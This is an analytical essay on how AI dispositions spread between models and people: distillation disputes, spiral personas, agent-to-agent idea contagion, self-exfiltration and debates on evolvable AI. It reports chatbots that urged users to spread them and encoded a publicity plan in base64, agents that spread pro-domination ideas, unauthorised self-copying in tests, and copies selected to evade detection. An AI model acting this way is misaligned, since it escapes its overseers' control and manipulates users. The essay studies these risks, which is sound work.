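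The argument resumed in July, after Moonshot launched K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied rumours that K3 was a distilled model and said its gains came from original work on the architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The next day Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, and joked that training a new frontier model in that time would be a Guinness record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

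Xia's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out some late training on them. It also doesn't address Anthropic's claims from February, which concerned earlier Claude models. Huang's denial doesn't rule out distillation either, since a model with an original architecture can still learn from another model's answers. But Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation about K3. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

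In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed distillation among the kinds of misuse the company had disrupted. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, summarises the new allegation that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its own models, but objects to others doing it without authorisation.

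### What a rival inherits

If Anthropic's figures are right, rivals collected enough answers to pick up even fairly rare habits. A quirk in one of every 10,000 answers would appear about 340 times in 3.4 million exchanges. Much smaller models learned a rare behaviour from 250 documents, though 340 examples may not be enough for a model of K3's size. A quirk that appeared only in conversations about grief, say, might not appear at all in exchanges about coding.

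Subliminal learning is most consistent between models that share a base model, and Moonshot doesn't have Claude's weights. With possible exceptions, its models would therefore inherit only the traits that Claude's answers display, such as a way of planning a program or a habit of praising the user's question.

The same reasoning applies to grading. Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against set criteria so that DeepSeek could use the scores as a reward in training. In Kim and Choi's experiments, judges from a different model family passed on no detectable hidden preference. A judge could still pass on an open preference, because if it gives flattering answers higher marks, training on those marks will make any student model more flattering.

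Open release gives many unrelated developers the same base model, and hidden traits should pass more easily between models that share a base. If two firms fine-tune K3.1 Pro and one trains on the other's published answers, filtering out everything that looks suspicious may not keep hidden traits out. Many people who fine-tune open models also train only an adapter, which one group of researchers thinks causes the subliminal effect.

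Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is probably true when a rival collects coding answers, because they contain few refusals and the rival can discard any it finds. But the rival may add its own safety training. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, and its statement includes no measurements of how the resulting models behave.

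Distillation makes a disposition's survival depend less on the company that first produced it. If Anthropic closed, habits that other companies had copied from Claude would remain in those companies' models. Which habits get copied depends on what rivals notice and want. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, and nothing suggests that MiniMax first checked whether the new model was better for its users' welfare.

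### When adopters can choose well

None of this shows that horizontally copied AI must be harmful. People who adopt open models can compare them, reject some and alter others, which resembles partner choice in squid and pea plants, though people can use more information than a plant has. On the day K3.1 Pro became available, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored the model at 55, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, and that it cost half as much. He also compared its drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual informal test, with K3's.

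In some ways, adopters of open weights are better placed than users of a closed chatbot. They can test the exact copy they will run and keep it if they dislike the next version. GPT-4o's users couldn't do this when OpenAI changed or removed their model. If a published model gives a hospital poor summaries, the hospital can fine-tune it or go back to last year's model without having to persuade the developer.

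This kind of choice works best when the harm is easy to see and falls on the adopter. For example, a coding model that keeps breaking a software company's programs loses copies because it harms its host, even though it spreads horizontally.

A rough calculation shows how much a flawed model's spread depends on whether firms notice the harm it does. Suppose the number of firms using an ordinary model grows by 20% a year. A flawed version is faster, so its use would grow by 28% a year if no firms dropped it because of harm, but each year it seriously harms a tenth of the firms that use it. If every harmed firm notices, blames the model and drops it, the flawed version's growth falls to 18%. It still grows faster than the ordinary model if fewer than 80% of harmed firms drop it. If each firm that drops it also persuades one other to do the same, that threshold falls to 40%, so public reports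 of failures could matter as much as each adopter's own tests.

Some harms won't show up in any test an adopter is likely to run. A model might leave a security hole in one company's programs but write sound code for everyone else. An adopter choosing among three million models also can't examine many of them closely. Hugging Face shows each model's downloads and likes, which are useful if earlier adopters checked the model. If they relied on the same figures instead, a flawed model could stay popular because it was already popular.

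Delayed harm gives a flawed model time to spread. If the harm in the example took five years to appear, the flawed version would have about 38% more adopters by then than the ordinary one, assuming both started with the same number. Other people would also have fine-tuned it, and their versions, released under different names, might have the same flaw. An employer could easily miss a harm such as staff slowly losing the ability to do a task without the model, especially if the staff who lost the skill had left.

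When the harm falls on other people, adopters may favour a harmful model even if they have perfect information about it. A fraudster may adopt a model because it writes convincing scam messages, and his success gives him a reason to run more copies. An ordinary firm may also keep a customer-service model that wears down people seeking refunds.

Adopters sometimes choose models that protect others. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, and they suggest that people use it for content moderation and legal compliance. A website has a reason to run such a model if it would otherwise face fines or lose advertisers, because those losses make the website bear part of the harm to others.

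When those who spread a model don't bear the harm it causes, much depends on what the developer does before release. People who might suffer a cyberattack had no say in who would download K3.1 Pro, and some adopters would have preferred the version that scored 90.5% on the hacking test. Moonshot could remove training material while it held the only copies of the model, but after publication, anyone with enough hardware and the right data could train the missing hacking skill back in.

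## Personas that spread through users and published text

People can spread a chatbot's character to new users and new models by pasting the right text into a conversation, without copying any weights. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes many people who did this that year, often at their chatbot's suggestion.

### The spiral personas of 2025

In a typical case, a heavy ChatGPT user announced in April 2025 that the chatbot had "awakened". In May the user posted an introduction on Reddit, followed by a long manifesto from the chatbot about its own consciousness. The user and chatbot signed their posts together and called themselves a "dyad". By July some such accounts posted almost nothing written by a human. The chatbots kept writing about the same subjects, such as recursion, self-awareness and a mystical "Spiral", so Lopez called the characters spiral personas.

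Users passed the personas on with two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona in anybody's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. A "spore" is a fuller description of a particular persona that lets a user restore it in a new conversation or move it to another company's model.

In *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update from CivAI, Lopez reported that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as spreading seeds, founding an online community or campaigning for AI rights. Some users copied messages back and forth so that two chatbots could talk. In one exchange, the chatbots switched to base64, a code that few people can read unaided. Lopez decoded the text, which included a publicity schedule of three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium articles a week.

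Lopez thought that most of the personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but that most cases did not involve psychosis. The effects varied widely, and at least one persona seems to have helped prevent a suicide.

### What a collection of Reddit accounts can show

Lopez searched hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, by hand to avoid the risk that an AI assistant would tamper with the results. The collection is good evidence that the pattern existed and took a similar form among people with little else in common, from grandmothers to software developers.

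Lopez found people through their posts and would have missed anyone who kept a persona private, so the report can't show how common the pattern was. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. That would be about one in 19,000 of ChatGPT's daily users, based on the 190 million given in Lopez's report. The 30% who started projects may also be too high for spiral personas in general, since people with a project have more reason to post.

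GPT-4o started the vast majority of the cases. But Lopez cites an estimate that it handled 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would have started most cases even if other ChatGPT models were just as prone to this. The timing is better evidence that GPT-4o was especially prone. It came out in May 2024, but Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, just after an update on 27 March.

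The judgement that most personas did harm is Lopez's own. One reader objected that people who believe a sentient being is in trouble, and post strange text to help it, are misguided altruists, not victims of a parasite. Lopez replied that a host's good motives don't settle whether something is a parasite. Lopez also admitted having tried to write that most cases were harmless, but could not do so honestly. Lopez is right about motives. But nobody else can check whether the personas did more harm than good, because the report gives few details of what individual users believed or lost, partly to protect them from hostile attention.

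### The pattern behind the persona

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026) takes the term "parasite" literally enough to derive predictions from it. Douglas argues that a pattern of information replicates, that it can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. He compares the pattern to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way.

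We can therefore infer little about the pattern from a persona's good intentions, if it has any. Suppose a chatbot writes, with apparent sincerity, that it cares about its user and is afraid of being forgotten. The user stays up until four every morning posting its story on forums, and a few readers try the same prompt. The expressions of affection and fear help the text spread whether or not the feelings are real. Douglas adds that selection could favour personas that appear to suffer, or even do suffer, because distress moves people to act.

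### Four routes and the harm they allow

Douglas borrows three modes of transmission from parasitology. Direct transmission happens through close contact, vector transmission uses a carrier such as a mosquito, and in environmental transmission the parasite survives outside any host, such as in soil. The longer a parasite needs its host to keep functioning, the less it can harm the host and still spread.

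| Route | Mode | What the user has to do | Harm to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting relationship with one user | Direct | Keep coming back | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
| Users who recruit others | Vector | Stay well enough to post | Can be higher |
| Text that enters training data | Environmental | Upload the text | Can be highest |
| Exchange between AIs | Mostly direct, between AIs | Nothing | Unclear, with no selection against it |

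These modes don't correspond to vertical and horizontal transmission. If users are the hosts, the pattern reaches new hosts horizontally on every route.

A lasting relationship between a persona and its user most closely fits the biologists' argument about helpful symbionts, since a persona that ruins its user loses its host. But the persona stays with one host rather than passing to that host's offspring, and its survival requires only that the user keep chatting. Douglas worries about personas that win as much devotion as they can while leaving the user just able to cope.

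A persona also gains no new hosts from a relationship that stays private. Suppose one persona keeps its user talking every day for 700 days but never spreads, while another exhausts each user in 30 days but each user recruits R others on average. Starting from one user, the second persona gets a total of 30/(1 − R) days of conversation if R is below 1. This equals the first persona's total when R is about 0.96, and if R is above 1 it keeps growing. So a mild persona can keep its own user talking for a long time and still be rare.

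Douglas suggests that a visibly unwell user makes a poor recruiter, though a dramatic breakdown can also attract attention. It matters which effect is stronger, because harm gives a pattern an advantage only if it increases the number of recruits.

### Text that trains later models

Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get spiral ideas into the training data of later models. This can also happen without anyone intending it. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, point out that social media may supply an especially large and extreme share of the text about AI, and some of that text is used to train the next models.

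Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, became famous enough that text about it entered later models' training data. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents 4,536 fairy tales that 12 models wrote under three conditions: with no instructions, with Bing's leaked original instructions, and with a prompt that evoked Sydney using only what they had learned about it in training. The last condition relies on models having learned the persona from published text, without being given Microsoft's instructions. Even when models can play a persona on request, it spreads by this route only if it also appears unprompted or people keep asking for it.

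If the models are the hosts, transmission through users and published text can be both vertical and horizontal. A manifesto that GPT-4o wrote might end up in the training data of a later OpenAI model, which is arguably GPT-4o's descendant, and of a Google model, which isn't.

Douglas is right that once a text is online, its writer's health no longer matters to the pattern's spread. That only removes a penalty for harming users, though, and a pattern that drove its users to collapse would gain nothing on this route unless they wrote more, or more memorably, as they got worse. Selection is also slow, with one round per training run, and the developer chooses the training data. Lopez and Douglas both recommend filtering out spiral material, which could block this route, though a thorough filter would also have to catch quotations in critical articles.

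### Exchange between AIs

AI agents that write to one another can spread ideas without a human passing them on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses* with teams of six agents working on a shared programming project. One agent had secret instructions to spread an idea and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file ended up clearly advocating the idea. In one run, the agents set up a project to preserve whale sounds.

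Love of whales spread more easily than harmful ideas. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the idea to the rest, the idea usually stopped spreading at the second step.

These results fill a gap in Douglas's argument. Taking humans out of the exchange removes the penalty for harming them, but the receiving models can still reject a harmful idea because of how their developers trained them. These refusals work like partner choice, with the model choosing. They would protect people less where an adopter had trained them out of an open-weight model.

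Ordinary agents talk about themselves a lot as well. Some agents on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and reply to each other, founded a religion called Crustafarianism (Michigan Public, 2026). *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), an analysis of the site, found that consciousness and identity were the largest theme, at about 31%, ahead of technical operations at 22%. But the agents' makers can give them personalities, so a popular theme may come from the makers' prompts rather than from other agents.

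### The predictions for late 2026

Douglas made four predictions. The first, which came with a fairly definite test, was that distinct strains would appear within about a year, some suited to long relationships and others to rapid recruitment on a particular site. Personas that still looked alike in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection, and parasitology would be a less useful guide if single personas mixed several routes of transmission.

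Personas are more varied now. In *Spiralware*, the psychiatrist Thomas Pollak surveys a market of apps that sell spiritual awakening, including "higher self" companions and chatbots that imitate living gurus. One character, the Architect, began in early 2025 as a free custom version of ChatGPT and is now a premium feature of a streaming service. But people designed these products for paying customers, so they are more like dog breeds than strains that diverged on their own, and they don't differ by transmission route in the way Douglas expected.

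The publicity schedule that Lopez decoded used three sites at once and asked recruits to try the prompt on several AI systems. That kind of mixing counts against the theory, but the schedule dates from 2025, before strains would have had long to specialise. Douglas also warned that if the phenomenon stayed small, there might be too few generations for strains to separate, and it shrank. The first prediction looks wrong so far, but it hasn't been tested much.

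The second prediction was that behaviour that helps a persona spread, such as seeking continuity or campaigning for AI rights, would last, while decoration such as spirals would drift. The evidence from *Mind Viruses* is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly rewrite the infectious instructions and kept the versions that spread best. Themes of consciousness and persistence recurred whatever idea the instructions promoted, as Douglas would expect. Words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes" also recurred, though they look like decoration. Douglas had allowed that some decoration might turn out to be useful. Another possibility is that Kimi's training data included the 2025 posts.

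Douglas also expected personas to evolve ways around countermeasures within months. Some chatbots were already using codes in 2025, before any real crackdown, so the codes can't have been a response to one. In the experiments with agents, a short warning in their instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. Ideas selected for their ability to spread among warned agents might get past such a warning more often.

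The last prediction was that harm would split into very mild and very severe cases, with fewer in between. This is nearly impossible to test with public posts, because people with mild cases have little reason to write about them.

### Contagion or a common source

Some readers of Douglas's essay doubted that the personas evolve. One argued that OpenAI's training had rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual talk, which some users love, and that the seeds and coded messages were superficial. The general objection that AI systems are designed rather than evolved is weaker for personas than for weights, because people and chatbots constantly rewrite prompts, which creates plenty of variation. The question is whether the pattern spread between users or they all got it from the same model.

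Several facts about the spiral personas fit a common source rather than spread from one user to another. Cases rose suddenly after an update, and CivAI says that the behaviour usually appeared without a seed. Some users were upset to find strangers posting insights they had thought were their own, which suggests that GPT-4o had produced the same ideas for both. TechRepublic reports that Lopez also got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data end in August 2024, so it can't have learned the pattern from the posts of 2025. In those cases the persona was recreated rather than copied, although Lopez's prompts may have helped produce it in Gemma.

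Contagion played some part, because seeds worked and users carried their personas to Claude and Gemini. Lopez also found one user who had apparently used only DeepSeek. But most of the pattern's success seems to have depended on GPT-4o. According to TechRepublic's summary, The Verge found that posts fell sharply after OpenAI retired the model in February 2026. The fall doesn't rule out contagion, because a contagious pattern might also decline if it lost the host in which it spread best. New cases among people who had read a seed but never used GPT-4o would be much better evidence for contagion.

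The main evidence that the pattern could persist without GPT-4o is that about half of the accounts Lopez had recorded were still active when Lopez checked them again in December 2025. Paying customers could still choose GPT-4o then, so the check is weak evidence about what happens without the model. Lopez gave The Verge the same proportion in 2026, which is stronger evidence if it comes from a new count. Even then, an account can stay active because its owner has made friends or found a faith, whatever the chatbot does. We also don't know how many accounts devoted to any other new enthusiasm would stay active as long.

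Accounts can keep a pattern going only if new ones replace those that stop. If half stop every four months, the average account lasts just under six months and has to bring in one new account in that time to keep the number steady. Brinsa (2026) reports in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, and that some of their owners seemed to be writing mainly for future training data.

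## Self-copying without permission and human control of AI reproduction

Someone who pastes a persona's seed into a chatbot or loads a model onto another machine has chosen to make a copy. In self-exfiltration, an AI system copies its own weights out of its operator's control. The copied file may be identical to one that a thief took or a developer published, but no human chose to copy it.

If the hosts are the people or firms whose machines run the model, self-copying without permission is horizontal transmission. The new machine's owner doesn't descend from the old operator and didn't choose the AI. If a model copied itself onto a hospital's servers, the staff couldn't test it first, as they could with an open model, and could reject it only after noticing it. Horizontal transmission can favour helpful symbionts when hosts turn harmful ones away, but here the host can't do so before the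 AI arrives. A copy might instead rent a server, in which case the owner would have accepted a paying customer without knowing it was an AI.

AI systems have copied themselves without authorisation in tests, as Müller and colleagues noted in July 2026. Events outside the laboratory have not gone as far. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Sourbut writes that AI agents have broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment, but that full escape was still hypothetical in early October. A few days later, ABC News reported in *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) that Anthropic believed small models might be only months away from being able to do this.

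### What an escaped copy would still need

An escaped copy would need electricity, working hardware and perhaps money. Human society supplies these for now, so a copy that wrecked society would probably stop running. But, like any other AI, it would gain no advantage over its rivals by helping to keep the power on. In the model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a lineage that can restore itself also has less to gain from serving the people who would otherwise repair it.

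Any closer coupling depends on whether the copy pays for its computing or takes it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe AI systems that pay their own way, whether or not they escaped from anyone. Such a system can fund itself when

E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over some period and C is what it spends in that period on running the model, renting servers, using other services, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. Its lineage persists if new copies start up faster than other people shut the old ones down.

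Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. They also cite another system that reportedly cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and those expenses could cover its running costs and have about $32 left over.

An agent that sold good translations would be more closely coupled to its customers, because they would go elsewhere if the translations got worse. But Qu and colleagues point out that an agent's persistence would no longer depend on any single user. An agent with 200 customers who each paid the same amount would lose half a percent of its income if it ruined one of them. Customers who bought scam messages would also pay as reliably as those who bought translations.

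Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. They relied partly on a 2025 test in which leading agents completed about 2.5% of freelance-style projects, and models have improved a lot since.

People have already built a small economy of self-funding agents. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to raise money and breed successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites a study of the system that recorded agents surviving or going extinct under market pressure, and descendants coming to behave differently from one another. People set these agents up to reproduce, so this isn't self-exfiltration. But it shows that an AI can pay for its computing without providing much of a service, since people often buy such tokens hoping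 to resell them for more.

Hu and Fangting also point out that when an agent on a blockchain runs out of money, it stops, but anyone can restart it by topping up its wallet, even decades later. If its owner had died in the meantime, nobody would be monitoring it, and the behaviour that survived would be whatever kept bringing in money.

An AI copy that ran on other people's machines without paying would have no customers to lose. Suppose each paying copy earns enough to start another every 50 days, and providers shut down 0.5% of paying copies a day. Their number grows by about 1.5% a day. Non-paying copies might each start another every ten days, while owners find and delete 9% of them a day. Their number then grows by about 1% a day, more slowly than the paying copies. But if they hid slightly better, and owners found only 8% a day, their number would grow by about 2% a day and they would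 eventually outnumber the paying copies.

The need to hide could favour unauthorised copies that do less harm. An owner might not notice a copy that used 2% of a machine's capacity but would soon investigate one that used 90%. A similar trade-off leads some parasites to evolve an intermediate level of harm. A copy might even help the owner a little by keeping rival intruders off the machine, as some malware does. Mostly, though, it would gain from keeping its harm too small for the owner to notice rather than from being useful.

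*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that selection among self-replicating copies will favour those that evade detection, make money efficiently and resist interference. Of these traits, only making money is at all connected to benefiting people, and a copy can also make money through fraud.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

An ordinary tumour dies with the animal it grew in, but a few cancers have outlived their first host. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* gives examples from dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine shellfish. Cells from one animal evaded the body's normal controls, spread to other animals, and kept evolving as a separate lineage long after that first animal died. Rainey uses these cancers to show that a lineage can arise inside a host and remain its antagonist.

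An escaped model would have a similar history. A company would have built it for its own purposes, using its own staff and computers, and the model would then spread to hosts that had nothing to do with the company. It could outlive the company, as the dog cancer outlived the first dog. It also wouldn't have to benefit new hosts to enter them.

The comparison fails because a tumour has nothing to offer a dog, whereas an escaped AI would keep the skills its developers gave it and might do well by selling them. Rainey allows that independent AI lineages could form partnerships with people, but expects their interests to diverge at times. Policing, sanctions or partner choice would then be needed to maintain the partnership, and it is hard to sanction an AI that can copy itself onto someone else's machine.

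In another respect, the comparison understates the risk. A devil's tumour has to reach a second devil before it kills the first, so killing quickly is a disadvantage. A weight file can run on a thousand machines at once or sit unused on a disk for years, and losing one host would hardly affect it. On the other hand, people who find a copy on one machine can tell everyone else what to look for, whereas devils can't warn each other.

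### The argument over breeding

Whether escaped copies would become harder to control over time depends largely on who controls their reproduction. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) contrasts breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, with ecosystem scenarios, in which they gradually lose that control.

Researchers have run small ecosystems of self-copying programs for decades. In a simulation called Tierra, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no one chooses which survive. Boudry recounts that such systems have produced parasites and even parasites of parasites, though only inside a sandbox.

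Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that the people who breed AI systems can stay in control of them. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for bigger ears, traits that don't make either species harder to control. AI developers, however, select for intelligence, and humans control other species largely because we are more intelligent. An organism can also be dangerous without much intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research about their paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

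The statement also warns that any imperfect control will select most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose defenders sweep the internet for escaped copies and remove 99% of the ordinary kind but only 90% of a rare variant. The variant then survives each sweep at ten times the rate of the ordinary kind. If it starts as one copy in 1,000, and the survivors of both kinds multiply equally fast between sweeps, it will make up half of all copies after three sweeps.

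This requires the copies to differ from one another. If they were identical, a method that detected one should detect the rest, and an escaped model that never changed would be much easier to deal with than bacteria. Copies could become different by rewriting their instructions, tools or code.

Boudry and Friederich take a calmer view in *The Selfish Machine*. Their test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats only partly pass, because most of them choose their own mates. Commercial AI passes easily, since GPT-4 didn't bring about GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models. A domesticated animal's temperament depends on what its breeders want, and people made many dogs meek by killing the aggressive ones or not breeding from them. Competition between AI companies therefore needn't produce selfish AI if customers and regulators prefer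 unselfish AI. But they add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI for its skill at killing.

In a PNAS commentary of July 2026, Boudry argued that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime. He had made the case for general readers that May in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). A longer version on his blog includes the example of chess programs, which people have selected for strength for decades without making them harder to control. That is true, but a chess program only produces moves, while an agent that writes code and uses the internet can act on the systems meant to contain it.

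Boudry's reply about open models is better. The April paper says that when many users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and alter a model cheaply, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that medieval crops also came from thousands of people making separate and often unconscious choices. He argues that no single type of AI is likely to take over if the people selecting it want different things.

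Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and accepts that it would be very hard to eradicate. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. That is some reassurance about extinction, but not about lesser disasters like smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people.

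It is also unclear how much of its training a feral AI would keep. A reader of Boudry's blog pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Hu and Fangting agree that feral animals don't turn back into their wild ancestors, but say the animals evolve in new directions under new pressures. An animal can also do harm through its normal behavior, without becoming vicious. Free-ranging cats in the United States kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year.

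### The reply, and how to measure the danger

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argued that when experts disagree and the collapse of society is possible, governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They accepted that self-copying in tests isn't a product of evolution, but said it makes a shift to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry responded that excessive precaution can also kill people, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He is open to a special rule for irreversible catastrophes and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how near the danger is, and much less about how to deal with self-copying AI.

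To make the distance measurable, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

- It can create new instances by itself.
- Its memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to those instances.
- These features can change, for instance through fine-tuning or self-modification.
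- Something favours some variants over others, such as market success or evading detection.
- It can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or a cloud service.

The test, in short, is "Can this system become a lineage?" Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of descent, covering components such as memories, adapters and merged models. They could release an agent only within explicit limits, such as a ban on the agent acquiring cloud computing by itself.

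Spore.fun seems to have all five properties, even though people launched it deliberately. That makes it hard to accept Boudry's claim that AI has been under total domestication for its entire history. Spore.fun isn't necessarily dangerous, because the five properties show whether a system could evolve, not how fast it would evolve or how much damage it might cause. Rana and Singh don't give numerical thresholds for these. The limits they propose would also work best before an escape. Records of descent might help investigators trace a runaway copy to the model it came from, but there would be no records for its later descendants.

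### When people choose what to copy

A baker might get her sourdough starter, a living mixture of yeast and bacteria, from her mother or from a neighbour. If the bakers are the hosts, the starter passes vertically from mother to daughter and horizontally between neighbours. Either way, she will keep feeding it if it makes good bread and otherwise throw it out.

Much the same is true of AI in a breeder scenario, where people choose which systems to copy, whatever the transmission mode. A daughter can abandon the assistant her mother left her, and a firm can adopt a model from a competitor on the other side of the world. Whether transmission is vertical or horizontal is therefore a poor guide to which AI systems will spread.

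*The Selfish Machine* contrasts AI development with the standard Darwinian case, in which traits pass only from parents to offspring, so lineages stay separate and successful ones can displace the others. AI developers constantly borrow from each other, so a useful trait can spread after the lineage that first had it has died out. A lineage's success is therefore a weaker guide to what later AI will be like.

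When a model self-exfiltrates, people no longer decide whether it is copied. Its spread then depends, like a parasite's, on how it reaches new machines and what happens to it when it harms their owners. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research statement, "absolute and complete". Such control is no longer possible for models whose weights have been published, but a developer can still prevent a model it keeps private from copying itself.

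### What breeders can see, and what they want

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Breeders have sometimes had nasty surprises as a result. Boudry and Friederich give the example of new potato varieties, which often turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again.

AI developers can miss rare failures, even though they can test a model far more often than a farmer can test a potato. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 random tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. Over a billion tasks, the model will fail about 10,000 times.

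A model might also behave well only when it appears to be under test. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. They have a point about scheming, but behaviour that fools a test can spread without it, as flattery can, because developers keep the models that score well.

Even a breeder with perfect information may want something that users or the public don't. The April paper warns that after a company has selected for docility, platforms may select for engagement and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, and says that such harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. He is right about the cause, although the cigarettes still harmed smokers. The cause matters for policy because a government can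 regulate a tobacco company but not a virus.

Boudry and Friederich's example of aviation shows when breeders' interests coincide with the public's. Competition helped make flying safer because passengers cared about crashes and an airline could lose its reputation over one. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. A plane crash is sudden, public and easy to trace to an airline, whereas slow harms from AI, such as loss of skill, are much harder to trace to the company responsible.

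Human breeders may also hand more of the work to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that the company sees a trend towards models designing their successors with little human input. Boudry and Friederich observe that an AI directing its own evolution wouldn't be undergoing blind selection. But the AI would then be the one exercising foresight. If people only approved the final model, they would still formally control its reproduction, but they would be choosing among candidates that an earlier model had designed, perhaps using tests that model had also written.
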